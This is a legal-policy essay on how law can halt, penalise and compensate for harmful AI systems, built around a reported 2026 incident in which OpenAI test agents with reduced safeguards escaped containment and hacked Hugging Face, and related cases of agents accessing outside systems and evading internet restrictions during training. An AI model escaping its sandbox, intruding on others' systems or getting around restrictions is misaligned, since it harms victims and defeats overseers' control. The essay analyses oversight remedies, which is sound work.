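In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with their safeguards reduced. It meant to keep the agents inside an isolated environment. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that they reached the open internet on 9 July and two days later entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents took part in the test and about 700 in the attack.

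Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected machines. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. To stop the agents, Hugging Face relied only on the right any company has to defend its own computers.

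The harm was limited. The agents read some internal data and obtained credentials, so Hugging Face had to replace the credentials and pay outside specialists to investigate. According to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets, which appear to have contained cybersecurity exercises and solutions. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that people download from it. Such tampering could have spread the damage much further.

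A halt order would have come too late to end the attack, but it could have prevented a second one. A power over deployment alone would have been almost useless for this. According to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol and another had not been released. Withdrawing GPT-5.6 from every customer would not have affected the test environment where the attack started.

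An export-control letter like the one in June would have done little better. It would have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from the models, perhaps including some of the people needed to investigate, while the agents continued operating. The FRONTIER Act's power would have suited this case because it covers development and internal use, but the Secretary would still have had to find that an attack that reached five customer datasets posed a risk of catastrophe.

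The investigation also showed that restricting models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight Chinese model instead. The researchers who objected to the June order had a similar complaint. An official who orders a developer to disable hacking tools should therefore allow exceptions for defenders from the first day.

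### Who could have to pay for the breach

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to contribute $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. The sum has little to do with Hugging Face's own losses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote about them.

If Hugging Face sued, it could try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which lets victims claim damages. Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the same law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread across thousands of computers and led to its author's conviction.

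Cohen and colleagues think that testing a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could count as reckless. But the relevant offence also requires the defendant to have *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation before recklessly causing damage. Robert Morris released his program onto the network on purpose, whereas OpenAI intended its agents to stay in the test environment. No court has decided whose intention counts when an AI agent breaks into a computer.

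Negligence is a more natural claim. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts to use it rather than strict liability if they regard AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's containment or monitoring fell below reasonable care, which is difficult while the industry is still working out what that means. But Hugging Face might not need to explain the agents' reasoning. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

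California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI would matter much more here than in the earlier hospital example, because the developer has no human attacker to blame instead.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the containment they relied on and who approved it, since a documented risk analysis can defeat a claim of recklessness. Such a record already works a little like a safe harbour, except that a court judges the quality of the analysis. The same record could lose a developer the case if it showed that staff had noticed a weak point and gone ahead.

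Most of the proposed safe harbours would not have protected OpenAI. Ball's immunity would not cover an escape from testing, and an unreleased model would probably not have had the certificate that the early version of SB 813 required. Like a halting power limited to deployment, these schemes focus mainly on products on sale and overlook harm before release. A scheme that covered testing should require containment as well as capability tests, because otherwise a developer could qualify for relief by carrying out the test that caused the harm.

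Public authorities have been more active than the victim. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. A nonprofit sued OpenAI in California on 29 September, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

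The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report that relays NBC News. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem every major laboratory has found.

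None of this has been proved in court. If Bonta is right about the number of incidents, his lawsuit has revealed information that neither a halt order nor OpenAI's own disclosures had. Some of those incidents may have happened early enough for an authority to act before July, if OpenAI had been required to report them.

### When a developer stops itself

OpenAI eventually stopped some of the activity that had gone wrong. On 18 August it announced that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

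A developer can pause faster than any agency can order it to, because it knows what it is running and does not have to prove that a pause is needed. It can also stop internal training that outsiders do not know about. But the developer decides what the pause covers and when it ends. The September incident came less than a month after OpenAI resumed its largest run, which suggests that the first pause had not solved the whole problem, although the two incidents may have had different causes.

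American courts generally do not let claimants use precautions taken after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, and a pause in training would probably count as such a precaution. This rule gives developers modest liability relief and makes a halt more likely, since their lawyers might otherwise worry that a pause would look like an admission of fault. A legislature could confirm that the rule covers AI. This would weaken victims' claims very little, because they could still prove negligence from what the developer did before the accident.

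Voluntary restraint may also become harder as competition increases. In July, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international ability to slow the automated development of AI. Perez points out that such proposals concern how fast developers build new capabilities and do not settle who may stop a system already running.

### The Medicare portal and late reports

In June, an AI system accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government found out in September, at least nine weeks later. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could have run its full 45 days in that time.

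A halt order in September could have prevented further access if the system was still running with the same weakness, but it could not have undone what happened in June. If the access had ended long before the order, a more useful order would have required preserving the records, deleting any copied data, and letting outsiders test whether the system could gain access again.

The delay would also affect compensation. People who aren't told about a breach can't change their passwords, watch for fraud or sue. By the time they learn of it, the logs showing whose records an agent opened may be gone. An Australian court would normally apply Australian law to an Australian patient's claim, so an American safe harbour would be unlikely to decide it. A domestic safe harbour would therefore give a developer that sells worldwide less certainty than supporters of safe harbours sometimes imply.

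A developer that reports an incident late may have only just discovered it, rather than hidden it. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Cohen and colleagues. Before the review, neither Anthropic nor these two organisations could have reported the access, because they did not know about it.

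A reporting rule should treat late discovery and late disclosure differently. Under a 21-day limit like the one in the EPA's Audit Policy, a developer that found an intrusion in September and reported it in time could get relief from a fine, while one that had known since June could not. Because the 21 days start at discovery, a developer could delay its deadline by leaving its logs unread, so the law would also have to require regular review of agents' activity.

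Even 21 days is slow for an authority that wants to stop a dangerous system. A first warning within a day or two would need to include only the name of the affected organisation and whether the system is still running. The full analysis could follow. The relief should depend on the early warning, because it is what makes a halt possible.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's study of past incidents gives some idea of how typical the three incidents are. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026, before any of the three occurred. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 entries to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

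For each incident, the models had to identify what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The study therefore records no stop for a security robot that ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016 and went back to its patrol, although the mall put its robots away a few days later. By the same rule, Hugging Face's defence would probably count as a stop and OpenAI's pause in August would not.

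Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or about 80 per cent. In the other 241, the most common stop was a private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision | 76 |
| An agency or other executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

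Public authorities account for 99 of these, or about two-fifths. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights, and 13 on private claims, such as tort or contract. The sample is small, but it suggests that a safe harbour that removed some private claims would not prevent many halts.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the rest, what was missing depended on the type of harm.

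| Type of harm | Share of cases where legal or institutional authority was missing |
|---|---|
| Economic | 92% |
| Societal | 90% |
| Informational | 83% |
| Physical | 20% |

There was a legal gap in the case of COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but the courts that heard challenges allowed its use to continue, and nobody else was responsible for withdrawing it. In most cases of physical harm, people lacked the technology to stop the system rather than the legal power. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky, and even an official with full legal authority could not have stopped it in time.

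The pattern arises partly because Perez counts deepfakes as legal gaps, reasoning that the missing pieces were a duty to remove them and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main problem is that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance would count many of these cases as technical instead.

The language models' coding is another source of doubt. Their answers on what stopped the system matched in 80 per cent of incidents, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Two coders who each answered "no stop" at random 80 per cent of the time would both give that answer in 64 per cent of cases. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.46 on what stopped the system and 0.32 on whether a stop was feasible.

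The two models were sometimes wrong even when they agreed. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the classification in five. He had picked difficult and important cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower, but the check shows that two models from rival companies can make the same mistake. His results still hold when he uses only the incidents on which the models agreed.

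The true share of dangerous systems that get stopped is probably higher than 20 per cent, because a system that somebody switches off before it hurts anyone rarely makes the news and so rarely enters the database. Agentic systems make up only about a tenth of the incidents, and were stopped in 32 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic tools. But the models' labels agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it.

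Most of the harms in Perez's study are small compared with the thresholds in Congress's bills, which is the study's most important limit as evidence for AI legislation. His figures support giving someone the authority to stop a biased scoring tool or a deepfake service. His study is weak evidence for the FRONTIER Act, because that bill's power would apply to almost none of these cases.

### Matching remedies to purposes

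Most of the remedies serve one purpose well and the others poorly. The June order ended access to Fable 5 within hours but produced very little public information. California's lawsuit has so far produced a lot of public information but has not ended access.

| Remedy | Ending danger | Compensating | Deterring | Producing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt order | Strong, if the authority knows about the system and its power covers internal use | None | Some, because a halt costs income | Some, if the authority must publish its reasons |
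| Damages | None directly | Strong, if the victim can prove the claim and the developer can pay | Good for harms the developer could afford | Good, but often years later |
| Civil penalty | None directly | None | Good, if breaches are likely to come to light | Some, through the investigation |
| Duty to report incidents | Indirect, by making an early halt possible | Indirect, by telling victims they have a claim | Some, because developers dislike publicity | Strong, if developers also have to look for incidents |
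| Voluntary pause | Fast, but the developer decides its scope and length | None | Little | Only what the developer chooses to publish |
| Relief from penalties for prompt reporting | Indirect, through earlier warnings | None, but leaves victims' claims intact | Weakens penalties slightly | Good, if relief is worth more than silence |

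## Hard cases at the boundary between relief and orders to stop

Relief for prompt reporting is safe only if the authority that receives the report can still act on it. A badly drafted statute can accidentally prevent this, usually by leaving open a question that a court must then answer during an emergency.

### When a statute grants relief and does not mention injunctions

Suppose a state law provides that a developer that passed a recognised audit "is not liable for harm arising from its model". The state attorney general then asks a court to order a dangerous model offline. The developer will argue that the court must dismiss the whole case because it cannot rule against a defendant who is not liable. The attorney general will reply that being liable for harm means having to pay for it, so the court can still order the model offline. Texas's HB 149 leaves room for the same dispute. Both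 readings are reasonable, and the model may keep running while the court decides.

A short saving clause could settle the matter in advance:

> (a) This section limits only damages and civil penalties.
>
> (b) It does not limit any power to order a person to suspend, restrict, withdraw or recall a model or system. A court considering an injunction against serious harm shall decide the claim as if this section did not exist.
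>
> (c) No notice or cure period in this Act delays an order needed to prevent imminent serious harm.
>
> (d) This section gives no relief from a penalty for disobeying an order.

Paragraph (a) defeats the developer's argument about the word "liable". Paragraph (c) would remove delays like the sixty days in Texas, and paragraph (d) stops a developer from using its good record to excuse defying an order.

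The second sentence of paragraph (b) requires the court to ignore the safe harbour when it considers a preliminary injunction. Otherwise, a hospital whose negligence claim had been abolished by the safe harbour would have no case on which to seek the injunction, even if the court's "power" to grant one were preserved. The hospital still cannot collect damages.

Developers could fairly object that this gives claimants back much of what the safe harbour took from them. A hospital that cannot recover $5 million could ask a court to shut down a product worth $200 million a month, and might use that threat to extract a settlement. The limit to serious harm reduces this risk, as does the requirement that the hospital show the order serves the public interest. A legislature that has given an agency a power to halt could go further and let only public authorities use paragraph (b). Where no agency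 has that power, private injunctions may be the only way to stop the model, so the legislature should keep them.

The clause would make little difference to the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because the bill gives developers almost no liability relief, but Congress could still add some. The bill, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

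### What happens to relief after a halt

Suppose a compliant developer has complete immunity from damages, and on 1 March the Secretary of Commerce orders it to suspend its model within 48 hours. Whether a hospital can sue over an attack then depends on when the attack happened and which rule the legislature chose.

| Attack on the hospital | All relief ends | Relief ends for later harm | Relief continues | Relief depends on the developer's conduct |
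|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February, before the order | Can sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |
| 2 March, while the developer is shutting the model down | Can sue | Can sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue if the developer acted promptly |
| 5 March, because the developer ignored the order | Can sue | Can sue | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| 10 March, using code the attacker got from the model in February | Can sue | Can sue | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |

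A halt order does not show that the developer failed to follow accepted practice, which is how it earned its relief. That is a reason not to end all relief, including for earlier harm, even though a model dangerous enough to halt in March was probably dangerous in February too. Ending relief retrospectively would also give the developer a strong reason to fight the order. If earlier victims have claims worth $300 million and a month's halt costs $200 million, defeating the order could save the developer $500 million.

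Letting relief continue whatever happens is worse, since it protects a developer that ignores the order. Ending relief only for later harm avoids both problems but is still too blunt, because it would expose the developer to claims over the attack of 2 March, which it was already trying to prevent, and the attack of 10 March, which it could no longer prevent. The early version of California's SB 813 could have had similar results, since its defence depended on whether the model was certified on the day of the injury.

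The best rule would grant relief for harm from use of the model before the deadline, as long as the developer obeyed as quickly as it reasonably could, but not for harm from use that the developer allowed afterwards. If the deadline is 48 hours and a developer can cut off access in one, it should not be able to keep selling the model for the other 47.

Relief may also need to end before anyone orders a halt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit finding state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse when they no longer hold. It warns that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. In the example, the audit might have assumed that the model could not use certain hacking tools. Once researchers prove that it can, protection for new uses of the model should lapse unless the developer responds promptly,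 just as a web host must act promptly on copyright complaints to keep its protection.

The attack of 20 February would then be a harder case, because the hospital could sue if the developer had already received the researchers' evidence and done nothing. This makes relief less predictable. A statute could reduce the uncertainty by counting the developer's time to respond from the day it receives a written report, so that the two sides do not argue about when it should have suspected a problem.

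### The halt order as evidence

A hospital that can sue will want to show the jury the halt order, because an official finding that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk sounds like proof that its developer was careless. The order does not prove that, since the Secretary would not have considered whether the developer took reasonable care, and the evidence behind the order might not have existed when the hospital was attacked.

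American evidence law does not settle whether a halt order can be admitted as evidence of negligence. Some federal courts have held that the rule against using later precautions to prove negligence does not apply to measures a government ordered. Courts can also admit official reports that contain factual findings. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), a case about a Navy training crash, the Supreme Court held that an investigator's conclusions in such a report can be admitted too. A judge could still exclude a halt order as unreliable or likely to mislead a jury. A final order under the FRONTIER Act would be easier to admit than a provisional one, because a final order requires a full written finding.

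If courts freely admit halt orders as evidence, developers will have another reason to contest them. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although claimants can use the facts its investigators collected. This lets the board reach conclusions about safety without deciding who will pay.

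An AI statute could do the same by making the order inadmissible to prove fault or a defect. It should mention both, because a rule about fault alone would not help a developer facing strict liability, where the dispute is over whether the product was defective. The exclusion should not cover the underlying test results and company records, and the order should be admissible to prove what the developer knew after receiving it. Otherwise a developer that kept the model running could claim that nobody had warned it.

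The same statute should stop developers from using the lack of an order as proof that a model was safe. The Secretary may not have known about the model, or may have found a risk of $400 million in damage, which is below the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

This exclusion would raise victims' costs, since an official finding is much cheaper to obtain than an expert witness. Victims would also need access to the evidence behind the finding. The U.S. House of Representatives text exempts IVOs' assessment reports from public-records requests, but this exemption would not normally prevent a court from ordering a developer to produce one. The text also requires IVOs and the largest developers to keep full copies for at least five years.

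### When the developer finds the danger itself

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

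The compliant developer's discovery does not seem to fit any of these categories. Its model can help with a cyberattack, but nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or used it to cause a catastrophe. The developer would also have to send the government regular summaries of catastrophic risks, but these would cover only risks from its internal use of models. The government would therefore depend on an IVO or the developer's voluntary disclosure to learn of a danger in a released model.

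Brundage and colleagues describe a safe harbour that could encourage self-reporting. Much like the EPA's Audit Policy, it would reduce or remove the penalty for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation. For AI, however, a company may save much less from the reduced penalty than it would lose if its report led to a halt.

Suppose a developer finds a danger caused by a minor breach that carries a $20 million fine. If it reports the danger, there is a 30 per cent chance of a one-month halt costing $200 million. If it stays silent, there is a 25 per cent chance that someone else exposes the danger, in which case it faces both the fine and the halt.

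| Developer's choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Report, without relief | $80 million |
| Report, with relief from the fine | $60 million |
| Stay silent | $55 million |
| Report, with relief, if a halt would cover only the hacking tools | $6 million |

Relief from the fine is not quite enough to make the developer report. An additional penalty of more than $20 million for concealment would be enough, and so would a narrower order. The last row assumes that disabling the hacking tools for a month costs the developer $20 million. The example leaves out the damages the developer could owe if an attacker found the flaw first. Those damages would give the developer another reason to report, which immunity from damages would remove.

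A promise never to halt a model whose developer reported the danger would be a powerful incentive to report, but it would leave the danger in place. The authority could safely promise developers a chance to fix the problem before it halts the model, whenever there is time. The FRONTIER Act already requires such a chance before a provisional order unless the danger is too imminent, and an early report makes it more likely that there will be time.

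Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. These tools could also make developers less afraid to report. If officials can require a repair within two weeks, a developer that reports early does not have to assume that officials will shut down its model.

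Fear of lawsuits can also suppress information inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that a review may help establish negligence if it shows that a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond properly. Employees may therefore tell reviewers less than they know. The paper suggests credibly anonymous interviews, whistleblower protection and compliance bonuses. A rule that a report is not an admission of fault would also help, provided victims could still use the facts in it.

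Researchers outside the company may be the first to discover the danger. By connecting the model to new tools, they could have broken its terms of service, and they might fear a lawsuit or losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting good-faith researchers from both, if they disclose their findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this in their own terms without waiting for a statute. This protection is unlikely to weaken a halt, because it gives the authority more evidence and does not reduce what the developer owes to victims.

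### The auditor that must report its client

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire an IVO to assess its safeguards at least every six months. The IVO would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. If a favourable assessment also earned the developer liability relief, a referral could cause the developer to lose both its protection from lawsuits and its product.

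The IVO has a reason to avoid making a referral, because the developer can choose another IVO next year. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting. They also describe how Boeing certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who represented the regulator perceived undue pressure from management. An IVO is more independent than those employees, but it would still depend on the developer for fees.

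The bill has some safeguards against a pliant auditor. The Under Secretary would have to refuse a licence to an applicant that is not independent of the AI industry, and an IVO that concealed a danger would risk losing its licence and perhaps its immunity.

However, some of the bill's other rules discourage a referral:

- **The clock.** The 72 hours begin when the IVO "determines" that the risk exists, so an IVO can delay the deadline by asking for more tests. The developer's own reporting deadline begins earlier, when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief.
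- **The licence.** An IVO that discovers that it approved inadequate safeguards has to report this within seven days. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if the failure resulted from a deficiency in the IVO's own assessment, so an honest correction could end its business.
- **The immunity.** It covers claims over a catastrophe that happens. If an IVO makes a mistaken referral and the government halts a harmless model, there is no catastrophe, so the developer could probably still sue the IVO for its lost income.

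The immunity therefore gives more protection to an IVO that carelessly misses a disaster than to one that raises a false alarm in good faith. A court might reject a suit over a referral that the statute required, but a small firm could go bankrupt before the court ruled. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors earn little compared with the liability they could face and may refuse to assess the riskiest systems.

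Congress could make the two jobs compatible with modest changes. The deadline could start when the IVO has credible evidence, and immunity could cover any referral made in good faith. An IVO that promptly corrected its own mistake could keep its licence unless its original work was negligent. All large developers could also pay into a common fund that covers IVO fees, though someone independent would then have to assign an IVO to each company.

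A more thorough solution would be to have one IVO decide whether the developer deserves relief and another look only for danger. The second could then make a referral without having to admit its own mistake. But it would need the same deep access to the company, and qualified auditors are already scarce. Keeping one IVO and sometimes having another repeat its work would be cheaper. The bill would allow this, because the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check an earlier one.

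This arrangement also needs a rule to prevent IVOs from creating a liability gap, which Brundage and colleagues define as a situation where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. If the developer escapes damages because an IVO approved its safeguards, and the IVO is immune because it held a licence, victims can sue only the attacker. Congress could strongly protect either the developer or the IVO without much harm, and the IVO has the better claim because its fee is small and the developer earns the profits.

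### Models that anyone can download

An order to withdraw an open-weight model can stop the developer from offering it but does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A popular download site might also claim that it acted independently of the developer. A statute could require such sites to remove a halted model once notified, much as hosts remove files that infringe copyright. This would make the model harder for an ordinary criminal to find, but a determined group could get a copy elsewhere.

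The last good opportunity to prevent harm is before release. Under the bill, releasing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer would have to publish its assessments no later than the release. If the assessments showed an imminent catastrophic risk beforehand, the Secretary could forbid the release while an order could still be fully effective.

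Damages matter more for these models because the threat of paying them influences the developer before it makes an irreversible choice. Kierans and colleagues observe that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that other people cause if the operators failed to secure their plants, and suggest that AI companies should likewise remain responsible for harm from misuse of their systems. By this reasoning, a developer that published a model without checking what criminals could do with it should not get relief just because somebody else committed the crime.

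The principle could discourage useful releases if applied too strictly. Open-weight models let researchers study AI. They also let defenders investigate an attack when commercial models refuse to help, as Hugging Face found in July. Because a developer cannot withdraw access from one abusive user of an open model, it may publish no weights at all if it is liable for everything anyone ever does with them.

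The rule that relief lapses when a developer fails to respond to new evidence does not work well for open-weight models either. The developer of a closed model can respond by disabling a tool. The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing the weights and warn people, but existing copies remain in use. Withdrawing relief anyway would make the developer pay for harm from copies it can no longer control, while keeping relief would leave victims with losses the developer could have avoided by not publishing the weights.

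A reasonable compromise would decide at release whether the developer gets relief, using a stricter standard than for closed models. The developer would have to test the model with its safeguards removed and after further training, because users can make both changes. It would keep its relief if those tests were sound and it later did what it still could, such as withdrawing the download and telling defenders about the flaw. This would give it a reason to test carefully before release and cooperate afterwards.

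Damages would still be an imperfect substitute for a halt. If an attacker has merged the model with others, it is hard to prove whose weights contributed to the harm. The developer may also be abroad or unable to pay. A legislature could require developers of the most capable open models to buy insurance or pay into a compensation fund before release. That would favour large companies over universities and small laboratories, so the requirement should apply only where the tests show a serious danger.

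### Mistaken halts and users who depend on a model

Perez uses an escalator's emergency button to show that a power to stop can fail in two ways. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. An unnecessary emergency stop can also injure people, because it takes effect immediately.

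Even a justified order to halt an AI model can harm people who rely on it. A hospital that uses the model to prioritise emergency scans may suddenly have to return to a slower method. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can halt in a "safe state", but Perez notes that legislation rarely specifies what that means. For the hospital, it could mean finishing the scans in progress and having enough staff ready to take over.

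A narrow order can avoid much of this harm. If the danger comes from criminals misusing the model, the authority can disable hacking tools or exempt vetted hospitals. An exemption leaves some risk, since an attacker could steal a hospital's login details. If the danger is that the model itself evades control, limiting who may use it helps much less, and a complete halt makes more sense.

When an authority has to start with a complete halt, lifting it in stages can limit the harm. Perez describes the end of the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as a structured reopening that depended on evidence. The FRONTIER Act would allow a similar approach by letting the Secretary lift part of an order, but it does not require a plan for lifting the order.

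Suppose the model is worth $200 million a month and an 18-day halt turns out to have been unnecessary. A complete halt costs $120 million. If the authority restores half the model's value after the first week, the loss falls to about $83 million. If the order disables only the hacking tools, which costs $20 million a month, the loss is $12 million. Compensation would move these losses from the developer to taxpayers without reducing them.

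Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides no compensation for a halt. A developer might claim that the halt was a taking of its property, for which the Constitution requires payment, but courts are reluctant to treat temporary safety measures as takings. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. If Congress wanted developers to have a right to compensation, it would probably have to create one.

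The law would then have to define a mistaken halt. The absence of a disaster is weak evidence of a mistake. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each month, none will occur in 98 per cent of months even if it keeps running, so most justified halts would look unnecessary afterwards. A fairer test is whether later examination shows that the model lacked the dangerous ability described in the order. An independent body should decide this, because the Secretary would have a reason to defend the original decision.

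If Congress pays only developers that followed recognised safety practices, it should also require them to have given the authority accurate information and to obey the order to stop before they claim payment.

If the law shields a developer that obeys a halt order from customers' claims for lost service, those customers bear part of the loss when the order is mistaken. They may also have had no chance to contest the order, so part of any compensation should go to them.
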